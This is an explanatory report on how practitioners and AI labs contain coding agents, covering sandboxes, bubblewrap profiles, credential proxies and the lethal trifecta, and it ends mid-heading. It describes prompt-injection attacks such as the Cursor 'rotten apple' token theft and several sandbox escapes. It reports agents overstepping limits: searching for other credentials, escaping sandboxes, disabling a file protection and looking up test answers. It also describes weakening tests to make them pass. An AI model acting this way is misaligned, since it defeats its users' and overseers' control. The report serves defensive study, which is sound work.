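# How security practitioners and open-source users contain AI coding agents, and how AI labs approach the same risk

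## Coding agents, sandboxes and two traditions of safety

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it read files, edit code and execute commands on a computer. Anthropic released Claude Code, one of the best known, in February 2025, and OpenAI launched Codex CLI two months later. Programmers use these agents to fix bugs, upgrade old software and try many versions of a solution, often without watching each step. An agent with the same permissions as its user can delete that user's files or send them to a stranger.

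Security practitioners and open-source users have mostly addressed that risk through containment, which means limiting what an agent can do, whatever it tries to do. AI labs have put much of their safety effort into the model itself, by training it, testing it and supervising its behaviour. Labs also ship sandboxes (environments that restrict the files, network and system functions a program can reach), and some of the most detailed public writing on containment comes from Anthropic's engineers. But security engineers start by asking what a program could reach if it turned hostile, while alignment researchers start by trying to make a model that keeps acting in its user's interest.

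### One short session

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The user's request goes into a prompt with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command in the shell, the program through which users type instructions to the operating system. The model doesn't execute anything itself. The software around it, called the harness, runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a final answer.

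Suppose a developer downloads a stranger's repository (a project's folder of code, with its history) and asks the agent to get the tests passing.

The agent first reads the repository. Everything it reads is added to the prompt, so the stranger's README file appears alongside the developer's request. This makes prompt injection possible, an attack in which the model treats text it reads as an instruction. Any password in the folder can also enter the prompt, which is sent to the model provider's servers. Damage can occur even before the agent reads anything. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes reports from outside researchers who found that Claude Code loaded a project's settings file before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a command that an attacker had planted there would run at startup.

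Next the agent runs the tests. Tests are programs, so a stranger's tests can do anything the developer's account is allowed to do. Tests written in good faith can also cause trouble if a configuration file points them at a live database instead of the copy the developer meant to use.

If a test fails because a package is missing, a coding agent may install that package, whose code neither the agent nor the developer has read. Simon Willison, an open-source developer who blogs about language models, gives an example of how this could go wrong in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). A package's instructions say to fetch some "model files" with a second tool before running the tests, and that tool sends out any data it can find. The step looks like ordinary setup, and Willison could not see how any automatic check on the agent's actions would stop it.

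The agent then edits the code until the tests pass and reports success. This can also cause harm, though less obviously, because the agent may have weakened the tests to make them pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend.

The traditional safeguard at each of these points is the permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Users tire of these prompts, and Anthropic found that they approved roughly 93% of them. Many users turn the prompts off and run the agent in what they call YOLO mode. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) calls this "so dangerous" but also the key to the most productive results, which largely explains why the problem persists.

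### A mistake, a hijack or an unwanted route

Harm in such a session can come from three sources, and a defence against one may do little against another.

The agent may mistake a shared database for a test copy, or a colleague's branch (a parallel line of work on the code) for its own. Nobody intends the damage, and a good backup often repairs it.

Someone trying to hijack an agent can keep trying. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, prompt injections against the model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. A failure rate that would be excellent for accidents is therefore much less reassuring for deliberate attacks.

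An agent can also pursue its user's task in a way the user would never have accepted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls such behaviour overeager and gives examples from the company's incident log. In one, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. Claude models have also escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and looked through a project's history for the answers to a coding test. None of these cases involved an attacker. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer errors but are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid, so greater capability may not solve the problem.

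These categories can overlap. Anthropic logged the deletion of some remote branches as overeager behavior, although a misread instruction caused it. The company also lists models that pursue their own goals, which it said it had not seen in practice, and users who ask for something harmful. Willison lists only accidents and prompt injection, and worries more about the latter. The choice of list matters because someone who considers only accidents and attackers may not plan for an agent that bypasses a restriction to be helpful.

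### Levels of isolation

Containment is attractive because it can work without anyone knowing which of these is happening. A credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. A sandbox's protection depends largely on what it shares with the host, the computer it runs on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every program's access to files, memory and network. The table lists levels of protection from weakest to strongest.

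| Level | What the agent has to itself | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | A home folder and its own file permissions | The kernel, the network, installed programs and any file other accounts leave readable |
| Operating-system process sandbox | A set of rules on which files and network functions it may use | The kernel, and usually the user's account and much of the disk for reading |
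| Container | Its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel, and any folder the user connects to it |
| Virtual machine | Its own kernel, files and list of processes | The hardware, the hypervisor (the software that divides the hardware up) and any connected folder |

The order is approximate. A strict process sandbox may contain an agent better than a carelessly configured container, and some containers put an extra layer between the agent and the host's kernel.

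Practitioners disagree about how much isolation users need. *The Sandboxing Manifesto*, published by NOFire, a company whose agents investigate faults in customers' systems, argues that nothing that shares a kernel should be called a sandbox. Its main reason is that a kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, while the software that manages a small virtual machine has tens of thousands, few enough for people to audit. The manifesto cites a benchmark by another vendor, Edera, in which language-model agents defeated Docker, the popular container software, in roughly half of 18 escape scenarios. Hypervisor isolation blocked all but one, which succeeded because of a misconfiguration. The benchmark is a vendor's test of vendors' products. Willison knows that agents can escape containers but still considers Docker a reasonable risk for most people. Both positions can be right, since NOFire's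 agents hold credentials to other companies' infrastructure, while most of Willison's readers are risking a laptop.

Whatever the level of isolation, protection also depends on what access the user gives the sandbox. A virtual machine that is connected to the developer's documents and has unrestricted internet access does little to protect those documents. This explains the interest in egress control, meaning rules on which outside addresses a program may send data to, usually set by an allowlist of permitted addresses. Some tools may also run outside the sandbox. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers, the plug-in programs that connect an agent to other services, have to enforce their own limits.

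Strong isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Anthropic put Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, and corporate security teams then found that their monitoring software could not track activity inside it.

### What the security tradition brings

Little of this would have surprised the people who built shared computers half a century ago. Five of their ideas and habits recur in practitioners' writing about agents.

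In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Forbidding all contact with other programs would prevent this, but Lampson called that rule "quite impractical". He therefore listed the ways a program could leak data: storage that an outsider can read later, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels such as the load on the machine, which another program can observe and decode. An agent allowed to contact a single website has a legitimate channel of this kind. Lampson also noted that a leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike bad work, which produces wrong results.

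Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The most quoted, least privilege, is that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Engineers now speak of limiting the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do if it failed or was hijacked. Every allowlist is based on another of the principles, fail-safe defaults, which means starting from no access and adding permissions one by one. A third, psychological acceptability, requires protection that people will apply routinely and correctly, and a permission prompt that users approve 93% of the time does badly by that standard.

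The term "confused deputy" comes from a "nearly true story" about the computing company Tymshare, which Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. A user told it to put debugging output in a file there that held the company's billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. Hardy concluded that the compiler acted for two parties, with authority from each, and had no way to keep the two authorities separate.

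A coding agent that reads a stranger's README while holding its user's passwords is a deputy of this kind, and arguably a worse one. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and authorise its use, so that the compiler would use the right authority for each job. An agent's prompt has no such separation. Codex labels each message with a role to indicate how much weight it should have, but the model still has to apply that weighting correctly.

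The practice of publishing flaws comes partly from a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called open design. They argued that protection should not depend on attackers' ignorance, and that an open design lets many reviewers examine it and lets sceptical users check for themselves that it is adequate. Today, a researcher usually reports a flaw privately to the maker, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Documenting how a product protects its users is part of the same practice. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Willison (2026) complained that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the products, and he praised Anthropic for documenting its sandboxing thoroughly.

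Saltzer and Schroeder described security as a negative requirement, because proving a system secure would mean showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. Nobody can show this, so owners authorise people to test their systems by attacking them. By 1975, testers had attacked many general-purpose systems, and in all of them users could write programs that obtained unauthorised access. The owner's consent distinguishes such a test from a break-in, and professionals put it in writing as rules of engagement.

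### Safety led by the labs

The labs' work starts from alignment, which is how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. Alignment training adjusts the model towards that behaviour. Labs also add guardrails, which are trained refusals or separate classifiers that stop a model from giving certain outputs or taking certain actions. They run capability evaluations to measure what a model could do in the wrong circumstances, and may use the results to decide whether to release it to the public. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged that the damage it could cause was too great. Once a model is in use, labs monitor its actions or the reasoning it writes out before acting.

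In Anthropic's auto mode for coding agents, a second model checks risky actions in place of the user and blocks those the user does not seem to have authorised. Anthropic reports that this model missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions collected inside the company, which is a small sample. Its engineers write elsewhere that such defences influence what an agent tends to do without limiting what it is able to do, so they are not enough on their own.

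A security engineer might conclude that a safeguard that fails one time in six offers no real security. The labs can reasonably reply that containment cannot tell a good use of a permission from a bad one. An agent whose job includes changing a shared codebase needs write access to it, and telling the right change from a ruinous one then takes some judgement about what the user wanted. Anthropic also points out that sandboxes need constant upkeep, because each new capability must be configured and tasks that need the network or the host break the isolation.

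### The older argument about boxing

AI safety researchers debated containment, which they called "boxing", long before coding agents existed, and they had in mind a machine far more intelligent than its keepers. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asked readers to imagine being locked at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, he argued, some piece of "helpful advice" would incidentally set the prisoner free. The forum user satchlj quotes the passage in *satchlj's shortform* and wonders whether anyone has had a really new insight since. In 2002 Yudkowsky turned the idea into a game, in which he twice played the AI in a private text chat and persuaded his gatekeeper to release him. He kept the conversations secret and called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) argues that even a perfectly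 boxed AI affects the world through its answers to questions. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites, as an objection to containment, a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm humans. The proof matters less for Lampson's sort of confinement, which withholds the means to do harm and so does not have to predict what a program will do. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) thought boxes might still constrain more limited systems. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, conceded that containment was no long-term solution but wanted it for testing. They treated it as a cybersecurity problem that begins with a threat model, a statement of who or what might cause harm, by what route, and what is to be protected. They also found that every major virtualisation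 and sandboxing product they examined had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. Coding agents may not count as more limited systems for long, since by August 2026 Willison was calling frontier models "astonishingly effective" at finding ways through firewalls.

### Who writes things down

Nearly everything known about how practitioners contain their agents comes from the blog posts, code, conference talks, bug reports and forum threads they choose to make public. This material is good evidence of how a method works and why its author adopted it, but not of how many people use it. For example, Willison lists three options for someone who wants YOLO mode: use a sandbox, use somebody else's computer, or take the risk. He adds that "most people choose option 3", and he is well placed to know, but he gives no count.

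Most of the data on how users supervise coding agents come from the labs. Anthropic's usage data indicate that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. In a trial that Willison reports, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic published the trial to support its decision to make auto mode the default, and paid testers may be less careful in a study than on their own machines. Even with a generous allowance for that, the typical user seems far less cautious than the people who write posts about sandboxes they built themselves.

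Published reports probably distort the picture of harm too. Researchers who find ingenious attacks can build a reputation by describing them, and vendors can use them to sell products. Someone whose agent deleted a folder has little reason to report it if they restored the folder from a backup.

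## Home-made jails for coding agents

In January 2026 the developer Fabio Akita published a shell script of about 170 lines that runs a coding agent inside what he called a jail. His post, *AI Agents* (akitaonrails, 2026), gives two reasons for the jail. An agent might delete files outside the project folder, where version control can't bring them back, and a compromised open-source package might send private data to a stranger. Agents ask before they run commands, but Akita expected everyone to get tired of answering.

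The script relies on bubblewrap, a small Linux program that starts another program with a restricted view of the computer. Flatpak, a system for distributing Linux desktop apps, uses it to isolate every app. Bubblewrap uses namespaces, a Linux kernel feature that gives a process its own version of something programs normally share, such as the list of running processes or the file tree. The jailed program starts with an empty file tree. The user then adds folders one at a time, either read-only or writable, and the program can't open or list anything else. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle fail-safe defaults, and bubblewrap applies it without administrator rights.

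### From a script to a project

The simplest version in Akita's post is a single command of about ten lines. It exposes a few system folders read-only, makes the current project writable and hides the home folder. Agents keep their logins and settings there, though, so the full script creates a temporary home folder and adds the hidden folders where Linux programs store their settings, except those on a short list of forbidden names.

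That list of forbidden folders weakened the design because the agent could see any folder Akita forgot to include, whereas an allowlist would have hidden it. He listed his encryption keys, Amazon cloud credentials and browser profiles but left out `.ssh`, where developers keep the private keys that log them in to servers. The January script therefore made those keys readable inside a jail with an open network. It also gave the agent access to the Docker socket, which programs use to send commands to Docker. Docker runs with administrator rights on the host, so an agent that can command it can reach the whole disk. Both gaps were ordinary oversights in a script Akita wrote for his own computer, but readers who copied it had the same gaps.

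After using the script daily for two months, Akita rewrote it in Rust and released it in March as ai-jail. *ai-jail* (akitaonrails, 2026) lists features the script lacked, including settings for each project, macOS support and a dry run that shows every restriction without starting anything. A new "lockdown" mode makes the project read-only, gives the agent an empty home folder and cuts off the network. The release came with 124 tests and added `.ssh` to the forbidden list, but it still let the jail reach the Docker socket by default. By August 2026, the documentation for *ai-jail 1.16.2* described access to the socket as "effective host root", meaning full control of the computer, and the tool allowed it only if the user asked.

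A less obvious problem was that a stranger's repository could arrive with a sandbox policy the stranger had written. In March Akita had counted it as an advantage that a project could carry its own `.ai-jail` policy file, because anyone who downloaded the project inherited the same sandbox. According to the release notes for *akitaonrails/ai-jail v1.19.1*, also from August, a project's file can't switch on certain capabilities or pull variables out of the user's shell. The tool also hides the file from the agent, so the agent can't read its restrictions and plan around them. The same notes credit four outside users for their reports, a kind of review that a script pasted from a blog may never get.

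*sandboxing ai agents from dclaude to addt* describes a developer who, like Akita, outgrew a script. The developer wrote a shell script to run Claude in Docker, then rewrote it in Go "when the shell complexity got out of hand". It later became a general tool that supports seven agents and restricts which internet domains they can reach.

### Whose sandbox to trust

Claude Code had offered its own sandbox since October 2025, and on Linux that sandbox also uses bubblewrap. Patrick McCanna, who builds software with several agents, still preferred to write his own. In *A better way to limit Claude Code (and other coding agents!) access* (McCanna), he objects that Anthropic put the restriction inside the program it is supposed to restrict. If a bug in Claude Code kept the sandbox from starting, the agent would run with all of the user's permissions. Both approaches require trusting the kernel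 and bubblewrap. Someone who wraps the agent from outside must also trust their own configuration, while Anthropic's version requires trusting its wrapper, its network proxy and the channel that delivers its updates. McCanna also wanted a method that would work for the next agent he tried.

He concedes that a user who writes their own profile bears the risk of a subtle mistake and has no team watching for new ways around the profile. He thinks many companies would be wise to rely on Anthropic's expertise. Akita's forgotten `.ssh` folder is a fair example of the subtle mistake he describes.

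Akita had a narrower complaint. When Claude Code's sandbox causes a command to fail, the agent can retry it outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission prompt, unless the user has turned that option off. An agent inside ai-jail can't retry commands outside the jail. An agent can also get around a rule that its own software enforces. In *Bubblewrap* (0o_MrPatrick_o0, 2026), a thread on the programming forum Hacker News about McCanna's post, the user dizhn recalls that the agent OpenCode could not read or write `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords. When dizhn pressed it, the agent copied a temporary file over the protected one and wrote a settings file that disabled the protection.

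Lists of permitted commands have a similar weakness. Akita's January post includes one for Claude Code that forbids `rm -rf`, the command that deletes a folder and everything in it, but allows any Python program, and a Python program can delete the same folder. In *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”* (Willison, 2026), Willison writes that he doesn't trust such lists. He prefers to assume that an agent can do anything the operating system lets its process do, and to set the limits in the operating system.

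Some users replaced the vendors' sandboxes simply because they were hard to work with. *custom coding agent sandboxing with nono* reports that the built-in rules often break and are painful to configure for each tool. The developer keeps Go build files in an unusual folder, which was enough to cause trouble, and settled on one outside sandbox for every agent.

### A bubblewrap profile, line by line

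McCanna's profile starts Claude Code in YOLO mode inside a jail. The table groups its lines by what they do.

| Lines in the profile | Effect inside the jail |
|---|---|
| `--ro-bind` for `/usr`, `/lib`, `/lib64` and `/bin` | The agent can run installed programs but can't alter them |
| `--ro-bind` for five items in `/etc` | Internet names, security certificates and account names work, and the rest of the system's configuration is absent |
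| `--ro-bind` for `.gitconfig` and `.nvm` | The agent can read the user's Git settings and use the installed copy of Node.js |
| `--bind` for the project folder | The agent can read, change and delete anything in the project |
| `--bind` for `.claude` | The agent can read and change Claude Code's login, settings and past transcripts |
| `--ro-bind` of `/dev/null` over three `.env` files | These password files look empty |
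| `--tmpfs /tmp` | Temporary files go in an empty folder that disappears afterwards |
| `--proc`, `--dev` and `--unshare-pid` | The agent has basic devices and sees only its own processes |
| `--share-net` | The agent has full use of the host's network |
| `--die-with-parent` | Everything in the jail stops when the program that started it closes |

Everything the profile doesn't mention is absent, including SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser profiles, photographs and other projects. McCanna includes a disabled line for SSH keys and warns readers not to enable it unless they know why they need it.

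The `.env` lines work because bubblewrap applies mounts in order, so a later mount can cover part of an earlier one. They protect only the three file names McCanna lists, so a file called `.env.staging` would stay readable.

In the *Bubblewrap* thread, Willison urged caution about the `.claude` line because that folder contains transcripts of the user's previous sessions, and a prompt injection could steal any secrets in them. McCanna replied that Claude Code has to write to the folder to renew its login, and that he would look for a narrower rule. Another commenter advised against sharing any writable folder between projects.

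The network line has no effect, because bubblewrap leaves the network open by default. A week earlier, McCanna had proposed a separate user account for Claude, then rejected the idea partly because it didn't restrict the network, but his replacement doesn't restrict it either. The profile also doesn't clear environment variables, the named values a terminal session passes to the programs it starts, so any password or access token the user has loaded into the terminal is available inside the jail. According to its documentation, *ai-jail 1.16.2* has the same gap in its default mode.

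Profiles like this one are usually specific to one machine. In *Sandboxing AI agents in Linux*, the developer Senko says he developed a similar script by trial and error. He suggests starting an ordinary shell in the jail, running the agent by hand and seeing what breaks. A tracing program can log each file the agent tries to open, and the user then decides which to allow.

### A delete, a theft and an upload

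If an agent in McCanna's jail misread a path and deleted the home folder, the user would lose the project and the contents of `.claude`. The user's documents, other projects, Git settings and Node.js would survive, because the jail either leaves them out or makes them read-only. McCanna marks this accident as one his profile protects against, but that is true only of the files that survive.

Git may not save the project, because it keeps the project's history in a subfolder that the command would also delete. Akita's remedy is a second copy on a remote server, which the agent can't change without asking. After a deletion, the user can download the project again, but loses any work that never reached the server and any files that Git ignores, which often include a local database.

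If the agent installs a compromised package that looks for SSH keys in the usual folder, the theft fails because the folder isn't there. In Akita's January jail, the same package could have read the keys and sent them out.

Finally, the package could upload the project's source code to a stranger's server. McCanna's profile doesn't prevent this, because the agent needs to read the project and the network is open. The package could also upload any passwords in the project, unless they are in one of the three masked files. In *Sandboxing AI agents in Linux*, Senko knowingly accepts the risk of losing project data, along with the risk of unknown flaws in the Linux kernel.

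Akita's lockdown mode would stop the upload by cutting off the network, but it would also cut the agent off from a model that runs on its provider's servers. It is therefore better suited to inspecting a stranger's code than to ordinary work with an agent. Blocking the upload while the agent keeps working requires a filter that allows only some destinations. Claude Code's sandbox has one, and Akita suggests running that sandbox inside ai-jail to get both kinds of protection.

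### Virtual machines, second accounts and finished products

Several people in the *Bubblewrap* thread wondered why anyone would bother with a light sandbox. The user bjackman thought it made sense either to supervise an agent that has full access or to leave it alone in a virtual machine in the cloud. Anything in between, he argued, combined the drawbacks of both. Another user, theptip, replied that the most likely disaster was an agent leaking keys by accident, and that a simple sandbox dealt with that. To theptip, the risk of an agent working patiently to escape seemed too small to justify the extra effort. Bjackman later wrote that a container was probably good enough for a confused agent but "definitely not good enough" for a hijacked one.

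The user emilburzo runs agents in a virtual machine on his own computer rather than in the cloud. He uses Vagrant, an older tool that builds the machine from a short configuration file. Other developers use Podman, which runs containers without a privileged background service like Docker's, or give the agent a separate user account. McCanna had tried a separate account first. He concluded that "security dies on usability hills" after constantly adjusting file permissions to keep the agent away from secrets.

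By November 2026 there were so many products for sandboxing coding agents that the security engineer Ashley Kingscote called the field "exhaustive and exhausting" in *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026). Later that month, in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), Nils Amiet of the security company Kudelski compared four that take quite different approaches: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell.

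Nono is the closest to a home-made jail. It shares the host's kernel and uses Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a process may access. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), the restrictions last as long as the process runs, and a newer feature gives each tool the agent uses its own narrow permissions.

Docker Sandboxes and microsandbox put each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine. According to Sekaran and Selajev's *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*, each of Docker's microVMs also has a private Docker engine. An agent can then run its own containers without the host's Docker socket, which avoids the problem with Akita's script.

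OpenShell, from the chip maker NVIDIA, runs inside a container and enforces a written policy. According to *Sandboxing AI Agents, Trivy Compromised, Pentesting AWS' AI Pentester*, an issue of the newsletter tl;dr sec, the policy covers files, processes, network connections and calls to AI models. Users can change the network rules while the agent runs, but the file rules are fixed from the start.

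Published tests of such products show no clear winner. TNG Technology Consulting set up a fake app with a file full of passwords and tried six kinds of attack against four sandboxes: nono, Claude Code's and two of TNG's own. Its *AI Insight #5* reports that none blocked everything, but all were better than no sandbox. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares products on separate measures and does not rank them overall. It found no product that combined a microVM with continuous public fuzzing (bombarding software with malformed input to find flaws). If a product has no fuzzing and no academic study behind it, the paper treats its security as unmeasured, even if nobody has published a flaw in it, which may only mean that few people have looked.

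Speed is becoming a weaker argument against virtual machines. Akita contrasted ai-jail, which starts in milliseconds, with development containers, which take seconds. But Pillar Security's *your ai agent will run untrusted code now what*, a vendor's survey of 14 sandbox products, says the hosted service E2B starts a microVM in about 150 milliseconds. Ai-jail still has the advantage of letting the agent use whatever the developer has already installed, including graphics software that is awkward to set up in a container.

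### Keys the agent never holds

A stronger sandbox doesn't protect the keys an agent needs for its work. An agent that tests a payment system may have to send the payment company a valid key with each request, and a hijacked agent could send the same key to an attacker. In the *Bubblewrap* thread, the user phrotoma couldn't see how an agent could use a credential without being able to steal it. An anonymous reply proposed a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that adds the key to the agent's requests as it relays them.

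Willison describes how this works in Deno Sandbox, a hosted product that appeared in February 2026. The user registers the real key and names the hosts that may receive it. Inside the sandbox, the key's variable contains a meaningless placeholder, which programs put in their requests as they would the real key. The proxy substitutes the real key only if the request is going to a permitted host. An attacker who steals the placeholder can't use it anywhere else.

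To do this, the proxy has to read the request, which web encryption normally prevents. Warski (2026) explains in *Docker Sandboxes (sbx) vs Sandcat* that the proxy decrypts the request, swaps in the secret and encrypts it again. This requires a custom security certificate inside the sandbox, because programs would otherwise refuse to trust the proxy.

Senko considered such a proxy too difficult to set up when he wrote his script, and suggested using separate keys for each project to limit the damage from a leak. Docker Sandboxes, Sandcat and Microsandbox have since included some form of key substitution, as has IronCurtain, an assistant by the security engineer Niels Provos. tl;dr sec reports that IronCurtain can run an agent in a container with no network of its own, while a proxy exchanges fake keys for real ones. Users write rules in plain English, such as requiring the agent to ask before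 publishing code, and IronCurtain turns them into fixed rules that don't depend on a model's judgement while the agent runs.

Substitution prevents the theft of a key but not its misuse. The anonymous commenter who proposed the proxy also warned that a malicious website might get the agent to delete everything the key gives access to, or to download all the data and pass it on. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, except that the proxy now holds the authority. It helps to use a key with narrow permissions, or a filter like OpenShell's, which can tell types of web request apart and might therefore let an agent read records but not delete them. These proxies handle web traffic, so a password for a database that uses another protocol needs separate protection.

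### The agent outside, its commands inside

Akita, McCanna and Senko put the whole agent in the jail. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) proposes leaving the agent on the user's computer and sending only its commands to a sandbox. He released three prototypes in November with the AI research lab Prime Radiant. One emulates a Linux computer in software, and the other two use virtual machines or containers, including Apple's. All three accept the same instructions, so any of them works with Claude Code, Codex or a smaller agent called Pi.

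In Willison's demonstration, one command starts the sandbox and connects the project folder to it. A second starts Pi with its built-in tools switched off, because those would act directly on the host. Pi then runs its commands and edits files through the sandbox, which has access only to the project. The sandbox has no network access by default. The user can add a proxy with an allowlist of hosts, have it insert credentials, and view a log of requests on a web page.

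Willison chose this design because it stops an agent from altering itself or its immediate surroundings, and because the boundary is easier to audit. It also solves two problems with McCanna's profile. Claude Code's login and old transcripts can stay on the host machine, where the commands can't reach them. The agent can also reach its model while its commands have no network access, so a command that tries to upload project code will fail unless the user has allowed a network host that will accept it. The agent still sends whatever it reads to the model's provider.

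The drawback is that the agent program itself runs with the user's full permissions. McCanna's worry about a bug in Claude Code applies here, since nothing would contain a tool that ran on the host by mistake. Willison is mainly containing the model's commands, while McCanna also wanted to contain the program that carries them out. A cautious user could put the agent in a bubblewrap jail and its commands in an external sandbox, but would then have to configure both correctly.

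Willison thinks the checks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents appear to work well, but they are part of those companies' products and depend on a model judging each action correctly. He was especially interested in people who want to try cheaper models or run one on their own computer. Such models make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection, so their users have more need of a barrier that works regardless of the model.

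### What gets past a jail

An agent's work has to leave the sandbox to be useful. *agent in prison* (2026), a developer's account of his own jail, says the jail doesn't protect against code that the agent writes and someone later runs elsewhere. For example, the agent could write a malicious database change that the developer then runs from an ordinary terminal, or that an automated system runs with access to live data. In July 2026 Pillar Security reported a related weakness in leading coding agents. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, traces it to software outside the sandbox that reads what the agent has produced. The obvious precaution is to review an agent's changes before running them, but this brings back some of the tedium that led people to use YOLO mode.

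*agent in prison* also acknowledges that a flaw in the shared kernel could let an agent out. It describes its jail as a boundary that guards against mistakes and misuse but would not stop a government's hackers. The documentation for *ai-jail 1.16.2* tells users to treat the tool as one layer of defense and to examine unknown malware in a disposable virtual machine. Even a virtual machine may not be enough for the most capable agents. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf one can't contain an agent skilled at hacking.

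Shared folders can connect jails that are otherwise separate. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on agents in isolated sandboxes that changed one another's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared store of downloaded packages. Ai-jail 1.16.2 gave agents in every project write access to the same package caches by default. Version 1.19.1 instead uses a private home folder, which excludes those caches unless the user adds them.

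An allowlist of domains still leaves open the legitimate channels that Lampson described. An agent allowed to download from a code-sharing site may also be able to publish there. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide to the sandboxes built into coding agents, makes the same point in a heading that translates as "The domain list is not content control".

Jails also cause problems. Recent versions of Ubuntu and Debian Linux stop ordinary users from creating the namespaces that bubblewrap needs. The ai-jail documentation describes two fixes, an exception for bubblewrap alone or a change that relaxes the restriction for the whole system. It lists the second as the simplest, so a user in a hurry may weaken a system-wide defence to get the jail running. Agents can also lose work, because files saved outside the project folder disappear when the jail closes, even though the save appeared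 to succeed.

### How many people use one

Reliable figures on how many people sandbox their agents are hard to find. The software directory Lib.rs, in its entry for *ai-jail* (2026), showed 52 downloads a month in the spring through Cargo, the package manager for Rust. Cargo is only one of several ways to install the tool, and many users may have chosen another. McCanna's post received 187 votes on Hacker News, which is a measure of interest, not of how many readers built a jail.

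Users no longer need to find a script to sandbox a coding agent. According to Cornelißen, GitHub's Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all came with a sandbox by October 2026. These products probably reach far more people than any home-made jail, and their makers are best placed to count how many users leave the sandbox on.

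## The lethal trifecta, a rule of thumb from an open-source developer

Anyone who builds a jail for an agent still has to decide which files, websites and keys to put inside it. In June 2025 Simon Willison published a rule for making that decision. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against any agent that can see private data, reads content a stranger may have written, and can send information to the outside world. His argument has three steps:

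1. A language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions in the text it reads.
2. An attacker who gets text in front of an agent with all three capabilities can therefore make it leak private data.
3. Anyone who wants to rule out such a leak must therefore remove at least one capability.

Willison was writing for people who assemble their own agents. Vendors had fixed almost all the leaks he listed, usually by stopping the agent from sending data out. But a user who connects tools from several makers through MCP can recreate the same combination, and none of those makers can prevent it.

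### Testing the argument

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison makes prompt injection look easier to fix than it is. Programmers fixed SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. He explains that a language model has no separate place for data, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a version of Hardy's confused deputy for which Hardy's cure isn't available.

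An experiment by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, which Willison described in June 2026, supports this. They found that models classify the source of text partly by its style. Attacks written in the style of a model's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time on average. Rewording the attacks without changing their meaning reduced the rate to 10%.

Models have become much harder to fool, though. In 2025 Willison saw a "very good chance" that a model would obey a web page telling it to email private data to an attacker. In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to trick it into revealing a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed. Willison accepts that the labs' training is working but still wouldn't rely on it where an attack could do irreversible damage. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software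 risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

Researchers have also shown many times that agents with all three capabilities can leak data. Willison describes an attack by Zenity Labs on the coding tool Cursor, in which a customer's support email automatically became a ticket. The ticket contained instructions for the agent to find a "rotten apple", a long string beginning "eyJ", and check it on a website. Such strings are login tokens, and calling one a "rotten apple" made the model less likely to refuse. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

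The conclusion depends on how much a leak would matter. David C advises against using a language model where the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, which implies that some systems can. A hobbyist whose code is already public has little reason to give up web search.

### An agent that fixes bugs

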